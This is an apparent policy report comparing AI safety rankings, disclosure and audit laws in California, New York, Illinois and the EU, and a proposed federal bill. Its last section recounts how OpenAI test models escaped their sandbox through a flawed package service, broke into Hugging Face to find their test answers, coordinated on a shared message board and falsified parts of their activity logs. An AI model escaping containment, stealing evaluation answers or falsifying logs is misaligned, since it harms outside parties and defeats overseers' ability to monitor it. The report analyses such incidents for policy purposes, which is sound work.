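This panel probably gives lower grades than a panel of industry engineers would, so the order of the companies is more reliable than their grades. The reviewers' views on catastrophe probably affect their grades most in the existential safety domain. Averaging the letter grades in the other five domains gives the same order, except that Alibaba and Z.ai swap places. This is only a partial test, because the same panel graded those domains too.

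The institute publishes the grading sheets and survey answers, so anyone can challenge a specific entry, such as the one on independent review. But it keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, and the reviewers used no fixed weights. Readers therefore can't work out how the evidence led to a particular grade, or whether one severe reviewer lowered it.

Mistral told Axios that the method penalises developers of open-weight models, whose customers choose their own safety controls. The complaint is fair for some indicators, such as the one on whether a company prevents customers from removing safeguards through further training, which is very hard once anyone can download the model. But a company with open models can still publish a safety framework and tests for dangerous abilities, and the institute found neither from Mistral. The Mistral model in the transparency index was closed,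 and Mistral still earned no points for disclosing risks.

### Why the two rankings differ

Eight companies appear in both indices. The third column of the table shows how many points each company earned on the 17 questions on risks, safeguards and monitoring in the transparency index.

| Company | Transparency score, 2025 (of 100) | Points on safety questions (of 17) | Safety score, 2026 (of 4.3) | Transparency rank | Safety rank |
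|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 11 | 2.66 | 1 | 1 |
| Google | 41 | 6 | 2.01 | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 12 | 2.28 | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 | 0.47 | 4 | 7 |
| Meta | 31 | 3 | 1.32 | 5 | 4 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0 | 0.87 | 6 | 5 |
| Mistral | 18 | 4 | 0.33 | 7 | 8 |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | 0.65 | 8 | 6 |

The two rankings are fairly similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.79 (identical rankings would give 1). This agreement is weak evidence that either ranking is right, because both teams rely heavily on company documents and can give more credit to a company that publishes more.

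DeepSeek's rank changes the most. It earned most of its transparency points by describing its model and how it built and released it. Only two points were for safety. The institute found no safety framework from DeepSeek and no tests for dangerous abilities. OpenAI overtakes Google because it disclosed twice as much about safety, though less overall.

Some of the differences come from timing. The transparency team scored xAI on Grok 3 and gave the company none of the 17 safety points. The institute looked at Grok 4.1, for which xAI had published some safety tests, and at the framework xAI had issued by then.

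The three companies with the highest transparency scores, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, have no safety grade because the institute mainly chose companies with the most capable models. IBM's transparency score of 95 therefore can't be compared with a grade for its safety practice.

### Scoring statements without checking them

Suppose Larkfield and a fictional rival, Merrow, both state that twelve qualified biologists tested their latest model for three weeks. Larkfield's statement is true, but Merrow used two biologists for an afternoon. Someone who scores the statements will give both companies the same mark, although Merrow would have scored lower if it had told the truth.

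The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual company claims and "must assume official reports are truthful". Public safety tests are a partial exception because outsiders can run them on a released model. News reports and lawsuits can also contradict a company, but they seldom reveal how it ran a test.

Anthropic's grading sheet records the company's statement that it had seen no sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress, which was one of its reasons for judging that Claude Opus 4.7 had not crossed the research threshold. The reviewers could judge whether that reasoning was clear, but they had no internal data to check it against. METR did have such data when it examined Anthropic's next Risk Report, and it found that the company had publicly understated how close it might be to the threshold. This finding doesn't prove the earlier statement wrong, but nobody could have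 settled the question from the published documents.

Scoring companies on what they admit can also punish honesty. A grader may now mark Anthropic down for the eleven-month filter gap it disclosed, while a company that had the same fault but never looked for it, or never reported it, loses nothing. Graders can reduce this problem by giving credit for a good response, as the panel did for Alibaba after one of the company's AI agents acted without permission.

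### How weights change a ranking

Google scored 41 points and OpenAI 35 in the transparency index, where every question counts once. Someone who cares most about safety might count each of the 17 safety questions three times.

| Company | Points on the 17 safety questions | Points on the other 83 | Total with equal weights | Total with safety questions tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 6 | 35 | 41 | 6 × 3 + 35 = 53 |
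| OpenAI | 12 | 23 | 35 | 12 × 3 + 23 = 59 |

OpenAI now leads by six points, although neither company has disclosed anything new. If the safety questions count double, the companies tie at 47.

The safety index gives its six domains equal weight, which is also a choice. It has four indicators for safety frameworks and nine for current harms, so an indicator on frameworks counts for 1/24 of the overall score on average, and one on current harms for 1/54.

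The choice of indicators matters just as much. The institute leaves out spending on protecting model weights from theft because companies rarely disclose it. This is sensible, since graders would have little evidence, but it means an important safeguard doesn't affect the ranking.

### Silence, easy points and old evidence

When graders find no evidence of a practice, they can't tell whether the company neglects it or just hasn't published anything about it. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside tests before release, while DeepSeek said nothing on the subject. Both got an F for risk assessment, so Z.ai gained nothing in that domain by answering.

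The rule of grading only the current model has a similar effect. The institute reported that no company had run a human uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people cause harm, on the model it was graded on. But Anthropic had run two on its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. A trial on an older model is weaker evidence about a newer one, but these two show that Anthropic can do this work.

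Graders may also miss public information. For 16 of the 100 questions about Alibaba, Wan and colleagues missed information that their AI agent found, and for another 16 the agent missed information that they found. Wan and colleagues warn that some of their questions may assume a Western model of oversight. Chinese companies may have to assess their models' security before release without publishing the results, so the Future of Life Institute gave its panel a summary of Chinese law.

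Companies can also tailor what they publish to the grading criteria. The Future of Life Institute introduces its advice to each company as ways to improve future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some of the advice, such as building a safety team at xAI, would take considerable effort, but publishing a whistleblowing policy is much easier than protecting whistleblowers. The panel also slightly raised the grades of some companies without frameworks because they had signed safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic".

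A detailed public scoring guide makes an index easier to game because companies know what earns a point. The institute's flexible weights make its index harder to game, but also harder for outsiders to check.

Grades also go out of date quickly. Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported the results on 8 July, with OpenAI graded on GPT-5.5. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to the public the next day. The grades also predate OpenAI's handling of Astra and METR's closer access to Anthropic, both of which had happened by December. The transparency index has a longer lag. Its team published scores in December 2025 for models that companies had chosen as their flagships in May.

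### What indices do well

Indices are better at showing what companies have not published than what they have done, so a low mark for a missing document is more reliable than a high mark for a well-described practice. Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework, and a company wrongly marked as having none can easily correct the entry by pointing to the document.

Gaps across the whole industry are especially useful to know about. For example, no company earned the transparency index's point on overlap between training and test data. The safety index keeps most of its indicators from one edition to the next, which makes it easier to see whether such gaps close. The institute kept 35 indicators for the 2026 edition and added two.

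Both projects have also led companies to disclose new information. Three companies in the 2024 transparency index earned about half of their points from facts they had not published before. Wan and colleagues report that companies also set up internal processes for answering the questions. In the safety survey, OpenAI said when its outside tests finished. The survey also collected details of how long testers had access and who paid them.

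Tegmark told Axios that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He has a stake in saying so, but more than half of the companies now answer the survey, after showing almost no interest at first. The pressure doesn't work on every company, since xAI answered earlier surveys but ignored this one.

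## Laws that require disclosure or audits

Large developers that ignore California's Senate Bill 53 risk a fine, whereas ignoring the Future of Life Institute's survey only lowers a company's grade. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws based on the same template, and the European Union has similar rules. All four require developers to document how they manage severe risks and to disclose some of that information, but only Illinois will also require them to hire an auditor to check whether they comply.

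| | California, SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with annual revenue over $500 million | The same | The same | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
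| What they must write | A framework, and a report on each new model | The same | The same | A framework and model reports, if they sign the Code |
| What they publish | Both, with redactions | Both, with redactions | Both, and a redacted audit report | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| What goes only to government | Incident reports within 15 days; summaries of risk from internal use | Incident reports within 72 hours; the same summaries | As in New York | The full framework and model reports; incident reports within 2 to 15 days |
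| Outside check | None required | None required | Annual compliance audit | External evaluation of the model, with exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | As in New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The law firm DLA Piper's analysis, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), finds that Illinois legislators generally took the tougher version where California and New York differed. They copied California's whistleblower protections, which the New York law lacks, and New York's higher fine for repeat violations.

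Under the revenue test, a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells almost nothing is not a "large" developer in any of the three states, however capable its models are. It must publish basic facts about each frontier model and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework.

### What the states make developers write

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the protection of model weights, risks from internal use and the use of third parties to assess risk. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each one. The law doesn't set thresholds or specify how strong the safeguards must be. A developer that rarely uses outside assessors could probably satisfy the third-party requirement by describing its limited use of them.

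The framework has to cover only catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evade control. Thousands of small frauds would not qualify, even if they cost more than $1 billion together.

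A developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the day it deploys the model. These laws' definition of deployment excludes only models that a company shares mainly for purposes such as development or evaluation. It has no exception for experimental products, so Google's excuse for the late Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, that the release was experimental, would be weak under these laws.

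The required report can still contain little detail. Every frontier developer must give the release date, languages, intended uses and similar facts. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part. A system card can serve as the report. The law does not require developers to disclose the code or prompts that outsiders would need to repeat a test, so a company could comply and still earn few of the transparency index's points for risk.

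Developers may make redactions they consider necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original for five years. In Illinois, no official has to approve a redaction.

Large developers send state officials a summary, every three months by default, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Illinois exempts these summaries and all incident reports from its Freedom of Information Act. The public will instead get a yearly report with anonymised totals, the first due by January 2029.

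The template also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Enforcing these rules requires someone to discover that a statement is false, but outside Illinois these laws don't require developers to let an auditor check.

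### SB 53's first year

The California Governor's Office (2025) said that SB 53 creates a way to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and lets the Attorney General seek fines for violations. Little is publicly known about how the reporting or the fines have worked.

The most prominent accusation under the law is the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. In December, the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) argued for a tougher law but mentioned no fine or lawsuit under the existing one. That suggests there had been none, but it doesn't rule out a confidential investigation.

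Bauer-Kahan's office writes that it is unclear whether any incident of the past year, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, was serious enough that companies were legally required to report it. Much of what the public knows about such incidents therefore comes from companies that chose to disclose them.

The uncertainty comes from the definition of a critical safety incident, which is nearly the same in California and Illinois. It covers four kinds of event:

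- someone gains access to the model weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

No one is known to have died or been injured in the Hugging Face attack, and no one has reported damage close to $1 billion, which leaves deception as the only criterion the attack might meet. The law excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to bring it out, and OpenAI could argue that this exclusion applies because its agents were taking a cyber test when they broke into Hugging Face. A critic could reply that OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking inside a controlled environment, not to make its agents escape. Even if the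 critic is right, the criterion also requires that the agents deceived OpenAI, and breaking into another company's systems does not necessarily involve that.

The definition has a defensible purpose, since officials who receive a report of every fault may miss the serious ones. But it mostly excludes escapes that injure nobody, which can be as informative as those that cause injuries.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, treats SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence for later laws. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government checks their claims. More than a year after the law passed, the report still listed basic questions about implementation, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. California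 has so far relied much more on trusting companies than on verifying their claims, and the report concluded that the state needs stronger arrangements for evaluation and must make sure government receives enough information about serious incidents.

Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised information about incidents. If the first report contains no incidents, readers will not be able to tell whether companies had none, decided that none met the definition, or failed to report them.

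### The Illinois audit

The Illinois legislature approved SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from disclosure to verification.

Illinois law requires a large frontier developer to retain a third party every year to audit its compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The duty to have a framework also begins on 1 January 2028, so the first auditors will have little record of compliance in Illinois to examine. They may be able to draw on more evidence from developers covered in California, which will have been under a similar duty there for two years. The Illinois statute sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so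 the first public report may not appear until well into 2028 or later.

**Independence.** The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor needs demonstrated competence, including experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that hires such specialists could therefore qualify. The law doesn't require developers to change auditors after a set number of years, and it doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client.

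**Access.** The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions address concerns about leaks, but they could make it hard for an auditor to keep evidence for a finding the developer disputes.

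The statute mentions "materials" but not staff or computer systems. An auditor could argue that logs are materials and that an audit consistent with generally accepted standards requires interviews, but a developer could dispute both points. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the people who wrote the ambiguous clause would be among the most useful to interview.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's section on frameworks and disclosure. If there were material deviations, the report must describe and explain them and recommend better ways of ensuring compliance. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for the framework have real authority. The report, which the lead auditor signs, must list the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest, the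 methods used and the kinds of information reviewed.

#### Can the auditor find a framework inadequate?

The audit mostly doesn't assess whether a developer's safety framework is adequate. If the framework promised only an afternoon of testing by two biologists, a developer that did this testing would pass, as in any compliance audit. The auditor could object if the framework left out one of the ten required subjects, but the statute sets no standard for how well it must address each one. The auditor's recommendations also concern compliance, so an auditor who suggested a harder test would be going beyond what the law requires.

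The auditor's one way to get closer to substance is the rule against misleading statements, since the audit covers the whole section of the Act that contains it. If Larkfield announced that its afternoon of testing had shown its model to be safe, the auditor would have grounds to ask whether the announcement was materially misleading.

METR found Anthropic's understatement about its research threshold by comparing the public and private versions of the August Risk Report. An Illinois auditor would have a legal right to make the same comparison. Anthropic might well succeed in defending its wording as reasonable and in good faith, but it would have to explain the difference to an auditor who had read both versions.

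#### Who sees the result

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the state's emergency management agency, which administers the Act.

The developer makes the redactions. DLA Piper points out that no provision explicitly gives any state body the right to see the unredacted report, even though the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. Where the statute lets officials request the report, it specifies a copy "with redactions". The legislature foresaw that officials might sometimes obtain the full text, because it exempted any unredacted copies they hold from public records requests. The Attorney General could presumably demand the full text in a lawsuit, but would first have to suspect a violation, perhaps from a report with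 the relevant pages redacted.

The auditor has no duty to alert the state. The Act provides no procedure for an auditor to challenge redactions they consider excessive, and the developer may have imposed confidentiality terms on the auditor.

An unfavourable report carries no automatic penalty, but it gives the Attorney General a description of material deviations, and a developer's failure to follow its own framework is a separate violation. Only the Attorney General can sue. The fine for a first violation, including failure to hire an auditor at all, is at most $1 million, which is about what Brundage and colleagues expected a moderately deep audit to cost. The maximum rises to $3 million for repeat violations, at which point a developer would save little or nothing by skipping the audit. These sums are small for companies of this size, and damage to a developer's reputation would probably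 matter more.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show compliance in some other way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

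The safety chapter calls for independent external evaluators to test a model for systemic risk before it goes on the market, in addition to the company's own tests. A company doesn't need external evaluators if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process. It also doesn't need them if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. In that case, it must take the added uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

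The first exception makes sense for a small update but requires the company to judge that the new model is no more dangerous. The second accounts for the shortage of evaluators, but a company could easily abuse it by offering poor access or a short deadline and then reporting that nobody suitable had come forward. The company must explain which exception it relied on to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models, so an official can at least question it.

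At least once a year, the company assesses whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed it. The evaluators do not have to check the company's compliance with the framework. The company sends its assessment to the AI Office, along with the unredacted framework and model reports. European officials therefore receive much more than officials in the American states. The public may get only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

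Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, restrict a model or order its withdrawal, and fine the provider. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

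The Commission's power to appoint experts is closer to an audit of adequacy than anything in the three state laws. But it doesn't produce routine audits, because the Commission must first decide that it needs more information about a provider's compliance or a model's risks.

### Rules for auditors in California and Virginia

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate auditors without requiring any developer to hire one.

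Senate Bill 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes it as a voluntary framework for independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess AI systems. These organizations must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and be independent of the companies they assess. The state's Government Operations Agency will direct the programme, and working groups will help to identify standards for AI safety. This could eventually help with auditors' biggest problem, the lack of an agreed standard, but SB 813 doesn't require developers to meet any standard the groups recommend.

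Assembly Bill 1405 is more like a licensing requirement for auditors. The agency must set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, with annual fees and a way for people to report misconduct, according to the bill digest on CalMatters. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that both laws define such an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law.

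That definition may cover voluntary compliance reviews. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so someone who checks whether a developer has the controls to follow its framework is arguably assessing compliance with state law. A group that carries out such a review in California might therefore have to register from 2029. METR's reviews of whether Anthropic's evidence supports its conclusions look less like covered audits.

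DLA Piper reports that a new Virginia law, SB 384, directs state officials to study whether a system of independent verification organizations would be feasible and what effects it would have.

California is setting up a registry of auditors before requiring any audits, while Illinois requires audits but leaves developers to find auditors themselves. Illinois's audits begin a year before California's registry has to exist, so at first neither developers nor the public will have an official list of qualified firms.

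### Government access before release

The federal government has also begun to examine models before public release, under an arrangement that Congress has not written into law. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement.

The arrangement has been less voluntary than that suggests. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could restore them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

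Government testers can examine classified subjects that private auditors can't. These episodes also show that the government can stop a release, which no transparency index or state audit can do. But *The Information* reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders depend on developers and occasional news reports to learn which models officials have tested, what they looked for and whether a finding delayed a release.

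### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in Congress, would put both kinds of audit into federal law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, with Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts and four other members as co-sponsors.

Every developer of a model above 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. Developers in two higher tiers would also face audits, and those in the top tier would need both kinds of audit.

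| | Annual compliance audit | Ongoing assessment of adequacy |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Large developers: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Very large developers: over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over three years |
| Question | Has the developer substantially followed its framework? | Do the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptable? |
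| Who does it | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | An independent verification organization (IVO) with a federal licence |
| Frequency | Every year | Continuous, with a report at least every six months |
| What the public gets | A summary and a redacted report | A summary and a redacted report, with official review of disputed redactions |

The compliance audit closely follows the Illinois text, with two differences. The auditor would have a right of access to records, staff and systems as well as materials, which removes the doubt about whether the auditor could interview staff. The audit would cover only the framework, whereas the Illinois audit also covers the developer's public statements about risk.

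The bill is less clear about whether the government would see the full compliance report. One provision gives officials access to the report with redactions. Another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the complete version to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Together, they seem to give the Under Secretary the full report, but a developer could dispute that.

#### How a licensed verifier would work

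The IVO would judge whether a model's protections are sufficient, which the Illinois auditor can't do. The IVO's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

This gives the IVO a legal test without specifying how to measure the benefits or the risks. Suppose two IVOs agree on the large benefits that Larkfield's model might bring to medicine, but one puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million and the other at one in a thousand. They could reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence, and no settled method exists for deciding which is right. To address this, the bill would require each licence applicant to submit its proposed benchmarks and methods, which the Under Secretary must find adequate. The Under Secretary can call on expert panels and would set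 minimum requirements for all assessments.

The IVO would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not rewrite it first. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it will respond to the recommendations. The IVO would then have seven days to state whether that response is adequate. If new evidence later overturned a favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to report it. These deadlines suit fast-changing models better than an annual audit does.

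The bill penalises a developer for refusing access or failing to respond, but it doesn't directly require the developer to carry out every recommendation the IVO makes. The Under Secretary would write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, at first for up to 45 days.

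An IVO could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. In return, it would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The developer would not share this immunity, which avoids the situation Brundage and colleagues warned against, in which neither the IVO nor the developer is liable.

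Fines would be much larger than under state laws because each day would count as a separate violation. A developer that went 30 days without a required audit could owe up to $30 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. Violating an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day.

The bill's computing threshold is a weakness because the Under Secretary could raise it but not lower it. If better methods let developers train dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to change the law to cover those models. The revenue tests in the higher tiers are still a problem too, because a company that spends billions on AI but earns less than $50 million in three years would not need an audit.

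The stricter assessments could also take a long time to begin. Commerce would have 180 days to write its licensing rules, and developers would have a year to comply from the day Commerce first licensed an IVO that could take on a client. If no applicant qualified for a license, the requirement would never take effect.

#### The override of state laws and the bill's prospects

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office states that the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for independent audits, incident reporting, or transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier AI. It lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the kind of law the bill targets. States could keep general laws, rules for people who deploy or use AI, protections for minors, and conditions on their own purchases.

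If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, for example, the federal compliance audit would be due by March 2028, and the Illinois audit would probably never take effect. The largest developers would eventually face a more demanding review than Illinois requires. If the federal regulator granted licences too easily or enforced the rules weakly, states could no longer impose stricter rules themselves, although their attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue over violations.

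The FRONTIER Act was still in committee as of September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In December, White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* described Congress as seemingly unable to agree on AI safety rules. If the FRONTIER Act does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

### California's bills for 2027

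On 7 December 2026, Bauer-Kahan introduced the ASSURE Act (Assembly Bill 1), which would fill many of the gaps that showed in SB 53's first year. It would make loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026 reportable and require reports within 24 hours, or within one hour to a suitable authority if lives are at imminent risk. Developers would have to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk both before using them internally and before releasing them. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it.

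Large developers would also have to accept state-assigned evaluators inside the company. METR has a similar arrangement at Anthropic, but only with Anthropic's permission, and developers in Illinois will choose their own auditors. Evaluators assigned by the state would not have to fear losing a client, though the state would still have to find enough qualified people.

The bill defines a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. This definition would cover a well-funded laboratory with no sales, which the revenue tests in the existing laws and the FRONTIER Act leave out.

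Other bills go beyond disclosure and audits. State Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act (Senate Bill 27) would limit the share of computing power that developers can use for AI research, set minimum spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models for AI research (Mowshowitz, *RTFB*, 2026). Senate Bill 11 would impose a moratorium. None of these bills had become law by early December, and California's legislature begins its main work on them on 4 January 2027.

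## Arguments for and against mandatory disclosure

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI announced the attack itself, although a California official later said that SB 53 had not required a report. The case is a useful test of the arguments over mandatory disclosure because outsiders can now reconstruct fairly well who disclosed what and when.

### What the public learned about the Hugging Face attack

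OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the test environment could reach the internet only through a service that fetched software packages. The models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in that service. They inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers to their test, and broke in to get them.

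Hugging Face stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had linked it to its own test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions a report to law enforcement but doesn't say whose agent was responsible, because the company didn't know. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) identified the models as its own.

| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed it | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An autonomous AI agent had reached some internal datasets and credentials |
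| 21 July | OpenAI | The attackers were its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one |
| 28–29 July | OpenAI | The name of the flawed software; four accounts on other services that the models had also used; the names of outside reviewers |
| Late August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research | About 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and 700 had joined the attack; agents had falsified parts of their activity logs |

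OpenAI's first statement left out what data its models had reached in Hugging Face's systems and how long they had been inside (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). By 24 July, other AI executives were publicly asking for more details (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). OpenAI published a fuller report about a month later (Underhill, 2026, *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*).

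At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. He spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings. The falsified logs matter because deceiving the developer is the only criterion for a reportable incident that the attack might meet. OpenAI could still cite the law's exclusion for evaluations, but the argument that the attack did not need to be reported looks weaker now than it did at the hearing.

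California requires companies to disclose when hackers have breached their data, but KQED points out that AI developers have no similar duty to tell the public when one of their models carries out such a breach.

SB 53 would have changed little even if it had applied. It would have given OpenAI 15 days to report the intrusion to the state, and OpenAI almost certainly made its public statement sooner than that, since the intrusion took place over a weekend shortly before 16 July. The state would also have kept the report private, because the law exempts such reports from public records requests, according to the law firm Sidley. The intrusion is therefore a poor argument for SB 53 as it stands, though it may be a good one for a broader law.

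### Risks that outsiders can't see

One argument for mandatory disclosure is that if a frontier model causes serious harm, many of the victims will have no contract with its developer. They can't discover the danger themselves, but they, or people acting for them, could reduce it if they knew about it. So the developer should have to tell them.

The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University holds a version of this view. Stephany Kim, a legal fellow there, said in an institute statement that AI companies shouldn't also be "the ones deciding what the public gets to know".

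The attack on Hugging Face supports the argument for mandatory disclosure. As an outsider, the company had to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events without knowing which model was behind them. Commercial AI models refused to help because their safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so staff used an open model instead. A timely warning from OpenAI would have saved them some of this work.

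But a reporting duty does little for outsiders if the developer isn't monitoring its own tests, because OpenAI, like any developer, could not warn others about a problem before it knew of one. OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May, according to Mission Local, but how much it understood then is still unclear.

Sceptics can also object that hardly anyone reads these documents. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, from CAIDP, a group that campaigns on AI policy, answers that reporters and researchers read them on the public's behalf. It adds that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against misuse for weapons, and that the public can't tell whether a company has done so unless it discloses its data. That is a good reason to ask about dangerous data specifically, but the California law that CAIDP is defending, Assembly Bill 2013, requires only a high-level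 summary of training data, which would probably not show whether a company had removed dangerous data.

### Promises that companies can withdraw

Voluntary disclosure lasts only as long as it suits the company, as several large developers showed when their transparency scores fell in 2025. A company that discloses a problem first may also be at a disadvantage to rivals that stay silent. A mandate would address both problems by requiring all developers to disclose.

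Company leaders promise a lot of openness. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as wanting to "be extremely transparent" and Anthropic's Dario Amodei as writing in September that "the public deserves to know what is going on". Ritchie worries that a company can always answer that it needs more time. METR's November study is another reason for caution, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

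After OpenAI's disclosure, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation and members of Congress demanded records. A company that had hidden a similar attack would have faced neither. But OpenAI's disclosure seems to have made it easier for others to follow. Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts of their own within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

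Voluntary disclosures can also be incomplete. Mission Local cites a later Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May, which the public hadn't heard about. OpenAI had written in July that it was finding a small number of other cases, none as severe as the attack on Hugging Face, but it did not describe the German incident.

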